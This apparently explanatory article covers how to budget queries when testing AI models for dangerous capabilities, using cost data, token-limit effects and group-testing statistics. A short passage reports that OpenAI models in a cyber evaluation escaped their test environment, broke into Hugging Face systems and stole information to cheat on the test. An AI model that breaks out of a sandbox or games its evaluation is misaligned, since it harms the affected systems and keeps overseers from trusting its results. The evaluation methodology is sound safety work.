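# Evaluating AI Models for Dangerous Capabilities on a Limited Query Budget

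## What a capability evaluation costs and what it has to decide

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would make severe harm easier, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software or helping a novice through the steps of making a biological weapon. AI developers run these evaluations on their own models, and so do government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and independent firms, often shortly before a release. The Frontier Model Forum, the large developers' industry body, describes their practice in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025). A developer names in advance the capabilities that would pose an intolerable risk without safeguards, tests new models for them, and uses the results to choose safeguards or further testing.

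Many capabilities are worth checking, and each check takes model time, staff time or both, so an evaluator may not be able to test them all thoroughly. Statisticians have worked on similar problems for decades. One of their methods, group testing, finds a few positive items in a large set by testing them in batches. Whether such a method saves time here depends on how long each test takes and what the evaluator needs to learn from the result.

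A probe is a task or question that tests for one capability. A query is one run of the model on one input, which can be a short question or an agent task lasting hours. The query budget is the total number or cost of queries the evaluator can afford. Models respond differently from one run to the next, so a capability has a success rate. The evaluator sets a threshold for that rate, and the capability is present if its success rate under the stated conditions reaches the threshold and absent otherwise.

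A capability evaluation depends heavily on "the stated conditions". Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines such an evaluation as a procedure that yields an upper bound on the score a model will reach on some measure of risk in a particular deployment. The evaluator specifies the measure, builds a stand-in task, draws out the model's best performance on that task, and extrapolates from it to the risk. Drawing out the best performance is called elicitation, and it includes prompting, tools, extra training and extra computation. If elicitation is weak, the result is no longer an upper bound. The Frontier Model Forum recommends matching the effort to what a realistic adversary would invest, and testing versions of the model with fewer safety restrictions, because motivated users can often remove those restrictions. Better elicitation draws on the same budget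 as broader testing, so spending more on one capability leaves less for those not yet tested.

### Finding, estimating and ruling out

Evaluators may need to find which capabilities a model has, estimate how strong they are, or support a claim that the model lacks one. Each goal requires a different amount of testing.

Finding a capability takes the fewest queries. If success cannot come by luck or by a grading error, one success shows that the model can do the task at least sometimes, and a handful of attempts will usually produce one. A model that succeeds in 30% of attempts will fail five in a row only about 17% of the time (0.7⁵). Evaluators who distrust single successes need more attempts. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a technical paper from AISI, counted a task as within a model's reach only if the model solved it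 in at least two independent attempts. With five attempts, a task with a 30% success rate passes that rule only 47% of the time.

Estimating a success rate takes many more attempts. Precision is usually measured by the standard error, which is roughly the typical distance between a measured rate and the true one. For *n* independent attempts at success rate *p*, it equals √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). To measure a 30% rate with a standard error of five percentage points, an evaluator needs 0.3 × 0.7 / 0.05² = 84 attempts on a single capability. Well-funded evaluators fall short of this. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* warns that its samples were large enough to show that success rises with budget but too small to estimate the true success rates precisely.

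An absence claim is a claim, with a stated error rate, that a model's success rate is below some threshold. The lower the threshold, the more queries the claim requires. Nine straight failures rule out a success rate of 30% with a 4% chance of error, while ruling out a rate of 1% takes about 300. The failures also have to come from a fair test. The Frontier Model Forum advises caution with negative results even from its most realistic tests, since poor experimental design can cause the same failures as a real lack of capability.

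A wide search and a deep one can require very different query budgets, and a method that finds a dangerous capability with few queries may be useless for ruling one out.

### Where the money and time go

Most of the detailed public accounts of cost come from benchmarks of ordinary agent work. These run the same way as dangerous-capability tests of agents: the model works through a task in many steps, and each step adds the charge for at least one call to the model. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports what it cost in June 2026 to run each of three frontier models once through five benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs, cost between $715 and $935 depending on the model, or less than $2 a task. A related set of 517 tasks that also involve images cost between $641 and $2,270. The choice of model mattered most on GAIA, a set of 165 general-assistant tasks,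 where one pass cost $122 with GPT-5.5 and $1,305 with the Claude model tested.

Costs vary even more when the software around the model also varies. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) found costs from 8 cents to $32 for a single SWE-bench task on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public project that runs many agents through common tests. Cost sometimes determines what gets tested. The project's own paper, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), left Claude Opus 4.1 out of one web-browsing benchmark because the run would have cost an estimated $20,000.

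For dangerous capabilities, the most useful figures come from AISI's study of cyber tasks, done with Irregular, a security company. AISI let each run use up to 50 million tokens (a token is the unit of text a model reads and writes, often a short word or part of one). The average run cost about $10 and the most expensive less than $60. Irregular's easy tasks cost under $1 a run, and a few of its hardest approached $100. Single runs are affordable, and the expense comes from running many tasks many times.

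Benchmark builders cut repeat runs first. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts the cost of one round of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, with nine models on nine benchmarks, at about $40,000. Running each model eight times on each benchmark raises that to about $320,000. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a benchmark of computer use, ran each model once, on the grounds that a run can cost thousands of dollars and that an average over more than 300 independent tasks barely changes between runs. That reasoning is sound for an average score, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know about each capability on a list, because there the errors on separate tasks do not cancel out.

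Model fees are only part of an evaluation's cost. In MLE-bench, where agents compete in 75 machine-learning contests, each attempt occupies a graphics processor for 24 hours, and Hugging Face estimates that the hardware for one pass costs $2,700, excluding model fees. Writing a test can cost far more than running it. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, the head of EquiStamp, an evaluation company, described a request to build a harder cybersecurity test from serious, unpublished software flaws. Doing that responsibly would mean buying the flaws on the exploit market for $50,000 to $100,000 each.

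A person or a model then has to grade the output. PaperBench asks agents to replicate machine-learning papers and grades the results against thousands of criteria. Hugging Face puts model fees at about $400 for one attempt at one paper and $66 for grading it with a small model. Grading with a stronger model would cost about $830, roughly twice as much as the attempt. Human experts are slower and more expensive. According to the Frontier Model Forum, automated comparisons with earlier models take days. Tests of whether a model removes a particular obstacle to harm, which usually involve expert review, take from a few days to a couple of weeks for models close to a threshold. Controlled trials that measure how much a model helps novices are so demanding that the Forum doubts they are feasible for every model.

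Outside evaluators may run out of time before they run out of money. In July 2026, testers told Axios that some developers were giving them days with a model before release, instead of the weeks they once had. Several groups often shared one access point with a usage cap and hit the cap before finishing. In a hypothetical evaluation where each agent run lasts two hours and the access point permits ten at a time, 900 runs would take 180 hours, or seven and a half days without a break.

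### What a fixed token limit misses

Most evaluators cap the tokens a model may spend on a task. The cap keeps costs predictable but also affects which capabilities the evaluation can find.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) compares the fewest tokens any observed model needed to solve a task with the time a skilled human would take. It covers 211 software-engineering tasks from METR, a non-profit evaluator, attempted by 20 models released between March 2023 and December 2025, and 78 of AISI's own cyber tasks, attempted by 11 models released between April 2025 and April 2026. Each cyber task involves breaking into a system to retrieve a hidden string. In both sets, tasks that take humans longer also required more tokens. The analysis uses only the successful run with the fewest tokens on each task, so wasteful runs cannot easily explain the trend, and the tasks themselves seem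 to require a minimum number of tokens.

AISI describes the relation as a power law with an exponent between 0.7 and 1.0, and illustrates it with round numbers: thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour, and billions for a week. If tokens grow as human time raised to that power, these numbers rise too fast. An hour-long task should take at most sixty times the tokens of a minute-long one, but the increase from thousands to millions is closer to a factor of a thousand. AISI has not yet published the full analysis, so the direction of the trend deserves more trust than its slope. *Think Fast* (2026), a study of how long a task models can complete without writing out their reasoning, supports the direction with a different measure. It found that when the human length of a task rose tenfold, reasoning tokens rose roughly fifteenfold.

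A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and they count as failures. About 8% of the tasks in AISI's cyber suite were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. In a harder exercise called The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, no model succeeded until AISI allowed at least 30 million. The limit affects summary figures just as much. AISI estimates the length of cyber task, in human time, that the best current models complete 80% of the time. That length is roughly 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The higher figure is an extrapolation, since AISI puts the longest task in that suite at 12 hours, but the gap is too wide for extrapolation to explain much of it.

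More tokens help on some benchmarks much more than on others. McFadyen and colleagues raised the token limits on seven benchmarks well above their usual values. On FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points, though the test used only twelve problems. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software benchmark whose usual limit is already around 16 million, nearly doubling the limit added 0.3 points. Scores on medical questions from HealthBench rose almost not at all between 16,000 and 10 million tokens. AISI suggests that extra computation helps where a model can check its own work, by running code or trying an exploit, and helps little where feedback is weak. An evaluator can therefore use fewer tokens on some probes without losing much, but has to find out which ones.

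The same tokens can also go into one long attempt or several short ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared a single attempt with ten attempts of a tenth the length, counting a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, splitting raised the share solved from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath, it raised the share from 62.5% to 65.3%, and only when the total was close to 10 million tokens. Short attempts don't help if each ends before the model can make progress. On its simulated networks, AISI compromised by giving several models an average of 15 runs at up to 10 million tokens and 5 runs at up to 100 million.

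### A cost model for combined tests

A pooled query tests several capabilities at once and returns a single combined result. To see what pooling can save, it helps to split the cost of a query into a fixed setup amount *s*, which the evaluator pays anew for every query, and an amount *p* for each probe inside it. A query with *k* probes then costs *s* + *pk*. Ten probes can go out as ten separate queries or as one pool of ten:

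| | Setup 9, probe 1 | Setup 1, probe 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten separate queries | 10 × (9 + 1) = 100 | 10 × (1 + 9) = 100 |
| One pool of ten | 9 + 10 × 1 = 19 | 1 + 10 × 9 = 91 |
| Reduction in queries | 90% | 90% |
| Reduction in cost | 81% | 9% |

Counting only queries would give the same saving in both columns. In general, pooling *k* probes saves a fraction (1 − 1/*k*) × *s*/(*s* + *p*) of the cost of running them separately. However large the pool, the saving cannot exceed *s*/(*s* + *p*), which is setup's share of the cost of a single query.

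Where real evaluations fall between these columns depends on the probe. Setup accounts for nearly all the cost of a short factual question that follows pages of instructions, but very little of the cost of a long agent task. AISI's trend implies that the probe's share grows as tasks lengthen, because each added task brings its own minimum number of tokens. Hugging Face also attributes the main expense of agent evaluation to the long run that each item requires. Caching raises the probe's share too, because many providers charge less for text that their systems have recently processed. Pooling then saves less, since the shared instructions are already cheap to repeat. *OSWorld-Pro* includes these discounts in its cost estimates because they change the totals substantially.

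Grading effort may or may not grow with the number of probes. An expert who must verify every answer has more work with each probe, while one who only has to decide whether anything in a combined transcript is alarming does a more nearly fixed amount of work. The benefit of pooling also depends on how the developer limits access. A pool of ten probes counts as one request under a cap on requests, but under a cap on tokens it uses nearly as much of the allowance as ten separate queries. The cost model excludes the cost of creating a probe, such as the price of an unpublished software flaw, because the evaluator pays it once however the queries are arranged.

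### The running example

Suppose an evaluator wants to check a model for 100 capabilities, and the model has 3 of them. The model succeeds in 30% of attempts at each of those 3 and, for simplicity, never succeeds at the other 97. The evaluator knows none of this in advance.

If each attempt at a present capability fails with probability 0.7, nine attempts all fail with probability 0.7⁹, or 4%. Testing all 100 capabilities separately to that standard takes 900 queries. Those queries cost $9,000 at AISI's average of $10 a run, $90,000 at the $100 a run of Irregular's hardest tasks, and about $420,000 at PaperBench's $466 per attempt, including low-cost grading. The chance of missing any given present capability is 4%, but the chance of missing at least one of the three is close to 12%. Reducing that to about 4% takes twelve attempts per capability, or 1,200 queries.

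These figures depend heavily on the 30% success rate, which in turn depends on elicitation. In AISI's illustration, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. At 5%, nine attempts miss the capability 63% of the time, and the evaluator needs 63 attempts to reach the 4% standard. Those 63 short attempts would still use fewer tokens than nine long ones (at most 126 million against at most 450 million), but this seems to favour short attempts only if each has a real 5% chance of success. A capability that needs 30 million tokens will not appear in 2-million-token attempts, however many the evaluator runs.

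Ending the tests for a capability after the first success saves only about 17 of the 900 queries. A capability that the model has would then take 3.2 attempts on average instead of nine, but 873 of the remaining 883 or so queries go to capabilities that it does not have.

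## Listing the capabilities and judging how many are present

The number of capabilities present, 3 out of 100 in the running example, depends on both the model and how the evaluator writes the list.

### From a threat to a list of probes

Developers' safety policies cover only a handful of broad dangers, including help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, autonomous replication (a model copying and running itself without human help) and automated AI research, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. A list that short needs no special search method, but it becomes long when evaluators break each danger into the steps that lead to it.

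*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes those steps as a ladder leading to a gate. The gate is the point where a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor. The rungs are what the actor needs to reach it, such as expertise, money, materials and access. Every actor starts with some rungs in place, and an AI model may add others.

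An evaluator can turn this picture into a list by fixing one harm and one actor, writing down every step between them, and crossing out those the actor can already manage alone. The evaluator also crosses out steps that no model can take, such as supplying uranium, although the actor must still complete them to cause the harm. Each remaining step is then tested with a probe. The list depends on the actor, because advice on laboratory technique could help a novice a great deal but a trained virologist hardly at all.

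Some developers already work partly in this way. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares AI companies, describes one company that based its cyber challenges on threat-modelling exercises and another that tested cyber knowledge separately from agent tasks. The biology tests for GPT-6.2, a pair of models that OpenAI released in November 2026, also cover separate pieces of research work. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes a test that uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics to measure whether a model can predict which hypotheses an experiment will support. Other tests cover inventing methods in computational biology and carrying out a simulated laboratory workflow without help.

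### How wording changes the count

"Can answer virology questions" and "can guide a novice to a novel agent" both describe biological risk. An evaluator who splits virology questions into twenty topics would probably find that a current model passes all twenty, and so count twenty capabilities as present. An evaluator who tests only for the second capability might count none.

Studies that CSIS cites show that the wording of a capability can determine whether it counts as present. In one, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people using only the internet. (If 20% succeeded with the internet alone, that would mean 54% with the model.) But a laboratory trial with 153 participants found no significant effect on completing a multistage procedure. "Helps a novice write the protocol" would therefore count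 as present and "helps a novice carry it out" would not, at least for the mid-2025 models in that trial. Anthropic also has separate thresholds for non-novel (CB-1) and novel (CB-2) chemical and biological weapons, and gentic.news reports that Claude Mythos 5 met the first but not the second.

The number of capabilities judged present also depends on the success threshold. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) gives results from an OpenAI test on recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine. GPT-6.2 Astra exploited them to run arbitrary code in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for the earlier GPT-6 Astra. Both models count as having the capability at a 30% threshold, but only GPT-6.2 Astra does at 50%.

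### Are only a few capabilities present?

Group testing relies on sparsity, the assumption that only a few of the listed capabilities are present. Pooling stops saving queries once roughly a third of them are present. The best public evidence of how many are present comes from system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models. OpenAI rates its models in three areas, and its Critical level is more severe than High. The table lists OpenAI's verdicts on GPT-6.2 Astra and the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, and Anthropic's verdicts on Mythos 5.

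| Model | Thresholds reached | Thresholds not reached |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Critical in cybersecurity; High in biology and chemistry; High in AI self-improvement | Critical in biology and chemistry |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Critical in cybersecurity; High in biology and chemistry | Critical in biology and chemistry; High in AI self-improvement |
| Claude Mythos 5 | CB-1 (non-novel weapons) | CB-2 (novel weapons) |

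GPT-6.2 Astra reaches the High threshold in every capability that OpenAI tracks, so its dangerous capabilities are not sparse at that level. It reaches the Critical threshold only in cybersecurity. Capability levels also change quickly. GPT-5.4 Thinking, released in March 2026, was the first general-purpose model with safeguards for High cyber capability, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). Eight months later, both GPT-6.2 models were at Critical for cybersecurity.

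Some verdicts are inconclusive. Mowshowitz notes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google's assessment of the model could not rule out various thresholds. An evaluator should treat the corresponding capabilities as possibly present. Published verdicts may also undercount dangerous capabilities, because thresholds that are hard to measure tend to end up as "not crossed", as gentic.news argues.

It is still unclear how many capabilities a model would have on a list of 100 narrow ones, and the number probably differs by domain. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a cyber evaluation escaped their test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face. By CSIS's account, they exploited an unknown vulnerability, escalated their privileges, moved between systems and took information that helped them cheat on the test. They would have had most of the capabilities on a list of the steps in a network intrusion.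 A list of hard targets would give a very different result, since Infobae reports that the 15 hardest cyber challenges in the GPT-6.2 tests went unsolved. It makes sense to keep such lists separate, testing capabilities in pools where few are present and one by one where many are.

A separate claim is that only a few capabilities drive the risk, however many are present. CSIS's account partly supports this, since on that account a capability matters only if it removes a real obstacle. But Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, argue that the greatest risks come from agents that combine several dangerous capabilities, such as long-term planning and colluding with other AI systems. If they are right, an evaluator cannot safely drop every capability that looks harmless alone.

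### Sparsity is not correlation

Capabilities are correlated if they rise and fall together across models because they draw on a few shared abilities. The correlation determines how much we can infer about one capability from a result on another. Sparsity concerns how many capabilities one model has, and a list can have either property without the other.

Suppose each of 100 capabilities has a 3% chance of being present. If they are independent, a model has three on average, and fewer than one in a thousand models have ten or more. Now suppose the capabilities fall into ten independent domains of ten, and a model has either all the capabilities in a domain or none of them. The average is still three, but 74% of models have none and the other 26% have at least ten, so an evaluator who planned for about three would be wrong about every model.

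That second list is easy to test by other means. One capability can stand for its whole domain, so ten capabilities at nine attempts each settle the matter in 90 queries instead of 900. Group testing and sparse recovery take advantage of sparsity. Item response theory, a statistical model from educational testing, takes advantage of correlation, and so do the adaptive tests built on it. In the version that Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, describe, the probability of success on item *i* is

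σ(*a*ᵢ*θ* − *b*ᵢ)

where *θ* is the model's ability, *b*ᵢ is the item's difficulty, *a*ᵢ sets how strongly success depends on ability, and σ is an S-shaped function that converts any number into a probability. With several shared abilities, *θ* and *a*ᵢ become lists of numbers. If one ability governs everything, a weak model has few of the capabilities and a strong model has nearly all of them. The correlation holds for both, but only the weak model's results are sparse.

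The number of shared abilities is an open question. Ilić and Gignac (2024) suggest that a single factor may underlie language models' performance, which Jo and Wilson treat as a possibility that needs better measurement. The question cannot be settled from the GPT-6.2 verdicts. Sol misses the self-improvement threshold that Astra meets, which could mean that self-improvement draws on a separate ability or only that Sol is slightly weaker overall. In any case, evaluators learn correlations from earlier models, and these may not hold for a model trained in a new way.

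### When harm needs every step

Many harms require an unbroken chain of steps. Jo and Wilson describe two ways in which a task can depend on several skills. In an AND task, the model needs all of them. In an OR task, any one is enough. Write *S* = 1 for a skill the model has and *S* = 0 for one it lacks. Leaving chance aside, the results are:

- AND task: *S*₁ × *S*₂ × … × *S*ₖ
- OR task: 1 − (1 − *S*₁)(1 − *S*₂) … (1 − *S*ₖ)

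An AND task chains several skills together and fails exactly when at least one is missing. Evaluators can use it to find the few skills a capable model lacks. For a weak model, they can instead use a pooled test, which checks whether any of several capabilities is present, to find the few it has.

A model might be able to do all but one of the 16 steps in a chain. To find the missing step, the evaluator first gives the model a task that requires steps 1 to 8 and supplies whatever the other steps would have produced. If the model fails, the missing step is one of steps 1 to 8, and if it succeeds, the missing step is one of steps 9 to 16. Halving the remaining group each time finds the step in four tasks instead of 16.

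This works only if the model reliably performs the steps it is capable of. At the running example's success rate of 30%, a chain of eight independent steps would succeed about once in 15,000 attempts, even if no steps were missing. Each step would need to succeed about 86% of the time for the whole chain to succeed 30% of the time. The evaluator must also be able to supply the missing pieces, which is easier for a stolen password than for a cultured virus.

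Success can also mislead. The statistical models Jo and Wilson discuss allow for slips, where a test-taker with all the required skills still fails, and for guesses, where one without them succeeds by luck or a shortcut. Agents that steal the answers to a test, as OpenAI's did, pass without showing the skills the task was meant to require. Blaming a failure on a particular missing skill depends on the evaluator's map of which tasks need which skills. When Jo and Wilson analysed seven open models, adding a "world knowledge" skill to the map markedly raised the estimates of social reasoning, because a lack of world knowledge explained some failures otherwise blamed on weak social reasoning.

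Showing that a model lacks a dangerous capability can take far fewer queries when the harm requires a chain of steps. If all 16 steps are truly necessary, it is enough to show that the model can't do one of them, as long as the actor can't get that step from elsewhere. Ruling out a 1% success rate takes about 300 failures, and the evaluator can use all of those attempts on the step the model is most likely to lack. The advantage shrinks if other routes lead to the same harm. Five routes with no step in common require five separate absence claims, but one is enough if the missing step is common to all five.

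### Ordering tests by severity

A further saving is possible if the tests have an order, so that a model that passes a harder test would also pass every easier one. Bova and colleagues build a theoretical model on a related idea. They place all tests on a single scale of severity. An AI system fails every test above its true level, *y*ₜ, and may pass or fail those below it. The evaluator's estimate is the most severe level that the system passes. A function *r*(*y*), called test sensitivity, describes how well the tests cover each level. The probability that the estimate comes out at or below some level *ŷ* is

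*F*(*ŷ*) = exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) d*u*), with the integral running from *ŷ* to *y*ₜ.

The integral adds up the coverage between *ŷ* and the true level, so better coverage makes a large underestimate less likely.

In Bova and colleagues' examples, the scale runs from 0 to 10 and the danger threshold is at 5. With a constant sensitivity of 0.5 per unit, as in one of their scenarios, a system at level 10 has an 8% chance (exp(−2.5)) of passing no test above the threshold. If sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6, perhaps because nobody has built the harder tests, that chance rises to 41%. Evaluators who test only at high severity do not see a model approaching the threshold. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the budget between tests near the current estimate and more severe ones. Tests below the highest level already passed cannot raise the estimate, so an evaluator can skip them.

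They do not calculate how many queries this saves, but the running example gives a rough estimate. If 100 capabilities are in perfect order, there are only 101 possible results, from none present to all present. Repeated halving finds the right one by testing at most seven capabilities, which takes 63 queries at nine attempts each. When only three capabilities are present, starting with the easiest and stopping at the first one not found uses fewer queries, about 19 on average if the evaluator moves on after each success. The chance of missing at least one of the three is 12%, the same as with separate testing, but here an evaluator who misses one never tests the harder ones.

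Real capabilities do not follow a perfect order, and Bova and colleagues say their own assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice. GPT-6.2 Sol is Critical in cybersecurity without being High in self-improvement, so progress in one area does not guarantee progress in another. Mowshowitz reports that even within biology, the GPT-6.2 models did slightly worse than before on tests for the High level but made small gains on tests for the Critical level.

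Assuming an order only within each domain is safer and still saves many queries. With ten domains of ten capabilities, the evaluator tests each domain's capabilities in order until one is absent. In the running example, this takes about 100 queries, whether or not the three present capabilities share a domain. The evaluator doesn't test anything past the first absent capability, so they should use some of the saved queries to check later ones at random.

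### Estimating the number present

An evaluator can estimate the number present from the previous model's results and a small random sample:

1. Use the same list and wording as for the previous model. If a definition has changed, rescore the old results first. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists updated thresholds for both automated AI research and novel weapons since the report before it.
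2. Retest every capability the previous model had. New models usually keep them, and a success ends the test early.
3. Test every near miss, meaning a capability at which the previous model sometimes succeeded but fell short of the threshold.
4. Draw a random sample from the rest of the list and test each item in it fully.
5. Work out the range of totals compatible with the sample, and add the capabilities confirmed in the earlier steps.

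For the fifth step, suppose *K* of *N* capabilities are present and the evaluator samples *n* of them. The chance that the sample contains exactly *x* present capabilities is C(*K*, *x*) × C(*N* − *K*, *n* − *x*) / C(*N*, *n*), where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The evaluator tries every possible *K* and discards those that would produce a result this low, or this high, less than 2.5% of the time. The remaining values of *K* form a 95% interval.

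With no earlier model to draw on, sampling from the full list of 100 gives these intervals:

| Capabilities sampled | Found present | Compatible totals out of 100 | Queries, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 to 29 | 90 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 to 42 | 90 |
| 30 | 1 | 1 to 15 | 270 |

Finding one present capability in a sample of ten barely narrows the range of possible totals. Pooling would save many queries if the total were 3 and none if it were 42. A sample of 30 can settle whether pooling is worthwhile, but it uses almost a third of the 900 queries that the evaluator hoped to avoid. Those queries also complete the testing of 30 capabilities. The intervals hold even if present capabilities cluster in a few domains, provided the evaluator draws individual capabilities at random, not whole domains. The intervals also assume that the tests are accurate. In the running example, nine attempts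 miss 4% of the present capabilities, so the true upper limits are slightly higher.

Earlier results help mainly by showing which capabilities are likely to be present. Suppose the previous model had two capabilities and eight near misses. The new model keeps both and gains one of the eight, and none of the ten sampled from the other 90 is present. The total then lies between 3 and 29, and the testing takes about 163 queries.

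To narrow the range further, the evaluator has to assume that the new model resembles the old one. Suppose the evaluator has sampled ten capabilities from the list and found one present. If they treat past experience as equal to 30 more results with 3% present, they get an estimate of about 5 in 100. If they instead assume that every share from 0% to 100% is equally likely, the same results give about 16 in 100. Bova and colleagues warn that evaluators who rely too heavily on past trends will be late to notice a sudden rise. For a sharply improved model, it is safer to plan for the upper end of the interval until more of the list has been tested.

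## Finding the present capabilities with yes-or-no pooled tests

In 1943 the United States was screening large numbers of conscripts for syphilis, and nearly every blood test came back negative. Robert Dorfman proposed that year to mix blood from several men and test the mixture once. A negative result cleared all of them, and a positive one showed that at least one was infected. *Group Testing* (Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett, 2026), a survey of the mathematics that followed, dates the subject from his proposal.

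Capabilities can take the place of the conscripts. A pool is a set of capabilities whose probes the evaluator runs together in one pooled query. It is positive if it contains at least one present capability and negative otherwise. A positive result doesn't reveal which capability is present or how many are. (Graded scores carry more information, and they need different methods.)

Most of the theory assumes noiseless tests, meaning that a pool tests positive if it contains a present capability and negative otherwise. In the running example, the model has 3 of 100 capabilities and succeeds at each of those 3 in only 30% of attempts, so a single query can miss a capability that is present. A test here therefore means a final yes-or-no verdict on a pool, however many queries it takes. We first compare the methods by the number of tests they need, and count queries afterwards.

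### The fewest tests any method could need

Each test has two possible results, so *T* tests can produce at most 2ᵀ different patterns of results. To identify the present capabilities with certainty, every possible set of them must lead to its own pattern. If *k* of *n* capabilities are present, there are C(*n*, *k*) possible sets, and therefore

*T* ≥ log₂ C(*n*, *k*).

In the running example, the counting bound is 18 tests. There are C(100, 3) = 161,700 possible sets of present capabilities, which is more than the 131,072 result patterns that 17 tests can give but fewer than the 262,144 that 18 can give. No method can guarantee the right answer with fewer than 18 tests, even if it chooses each pool based on earlier results. With 20 capabilities present instead of 3, there are about 5.4 × 10²⁰ possible sets and the bound rises to 69.

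Accepting some risk of error lowers the bound only a little. Aldridge and colleagues give an upper limit of 2ᵀ/C(*n*, *k*) on the chance of finding exactly the right set with *T* tests. In the running example, this limit is 81% with 17 tests and 20% with 15.

The bound treats every set of *k* capabilities as equally likely. If capabilities cluster, the evaluator has fewer possibilities to tell apart. Finding ten present capabilities scattered over the list takes at least 44 tests. If the evaluator knows that they fill exactly one of ten domains, there are ten possibilities, and four tests on pools of whole domains are enough.

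### Dorfman's two stages

Dorfman's scheme is the simplest way to get some of this saving:

1. Divide the list into pools of *m* capabilities.
2. Test each pool.
3. Mark every capability in a negative pool as absent.
4. Test each capability in a positive pool separately.

Suppose each capability is present with probability *p*, independently of the others. A pool is then negative with probability (1 − *p*)ᵐ, and the average number of tests per capability is

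1/*m* + 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵐ.

The 1/*m* term is each capability's share of its pool's test, and the rest is the chance that it needs a test of its own. Larger pools reduce the first part and increase the second. With 3% of capabilities present, pools of six are best, at 0.334 tests per capability, or about 33 for the whole list. Wolf (1985) gives a rule of thumb for small *p*, in which the best pool size is about 1/√*p* and requires about 2√*p* tests per capability. At 3%, this gives pools of 5.8 and 0.35 tests per capability. In the worst case, the three present capabilities fall into three different pools of six, and the evaluator needs 17 pooled tests plus 18 separate ones, or 35 in total.

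If a pool is positive and every member but the last has tested negative, the last must be present, but Dorfman's scheme still tests it. *Revisiting nested group testing procedures* (2016) describes a modified version from 1959 that skips this test. An evaluator of language models should probably keep this last test, because skipping it means reporting a dangerous capability without having seen the model use it in a separate test.

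Putting each capability in two pools saves more tests. The evaluator arranges the list in a ten-by-ten grid and tests each row and each column as one pool, which takes 20 tests. Only capabilities where a positive row crosses a positive column can be present. Three present capabilities lie in at most three rows and three columns, which leaves at most nine crossings to test separately. The total is at most 29 tests, still in two rounds.

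The number of rounds matters when each test is slow. According to Aldridge and colleagues, Dorfman's method was the most widely used pooling method for Covid-19, partly because laboratory tests took a long time and the method needs only two rounds. The University of Cambridge used it to screen students in pools of about eight. Long agent tasks are also slow, so each extra round means waiting for another set of runs to finish.

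### Binary splitting

Binary splitting uses more rounds and fewer tests. The evaluator tests the whole list as one pool and, if the result is positive, tests half of it. If that half tests negative, the other half must contain a present capability, so one test is enough to choose which half to divide next. For a list of 100, at most seven halvings isolate one present capability. The evaluator sets it aside and repeats the process on everything not yet cleared, until the remaining pool tests negative. Finding three capabilities takes at most 3 × (1 + 7) + 1 = 25 tests, including the last one to confirm that none are left. The evaluator doesn't need to estimate how many capabilities are present.

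Some of those tests reveal very little. If three capabilities in a hundred are present, a test of all hundred will be positive. Hwang's generalized binary splitting avoids this by starting with smaller pools, whose results are harder to predict. If at most *k* of *n* remaining capabilities are present, the starting pool is the largest power of two no greater than (*n* − *k* + 1)/*k*. With *k* = 3 and *n* = 100, the pool has 32 capabilities.

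If the pool of 32 is negative, one test has cleared 32 capabilities. If it is positive, five halvings find a present capability, for six tests in all. The evaluator then updates *n* and *k* and chooses a new pool size. The longest path in the running example goes as follows:

- A pool of 32 is positive, and splitting it finds the first capability (6 tests).
- A second pool of 32 is negative (1 test).
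- A third pool of 32 is positive, and splitting it finds the second capability (6 tests).
- A pool of 64 is positive, and splitting it finds the last one (7 tests).

That makes 20 tests, two more than the counting bound. The procedure stops there because the evaluator knows that at most three capabilities are present. Without that knowledge, they would need at least one more test to check the remaining capabilities.

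Aldridge and colleagues state that repeatedly halving the whole list finds all *k* present capabilities in *k* log₂ *n* tests plus a term proportional to *k*. They also state that starting with pools of about *n*/*k* reduces this to *k* log₂(*n*/*k*) plus a term proportional to *k*, which is close to the counting bound when few capabilities are present. Both guarantees hold with certainty, but only if the tests are noiseless and the evaluator can choose each pool after seeing the last result. Running up to 20 tests in sequence could take longer than running Dorfman's 35 tests in two rounds.

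### Pools fixed in advance

A non-adaptive design fixes every pool before testing starts, so all the tests can run at once. A simple version chooses the pools at random:

1. Decide on the number of pools, *T*.
2. Put each capability into each pool with probability 1/(*k* + 1). With three present, that is one chance in four, so a pool holds about 25 capabilities.
3. Test all the pools.
4. Mark as absent every capability that appears in at least one negative pool.
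5. Report the rest as present.

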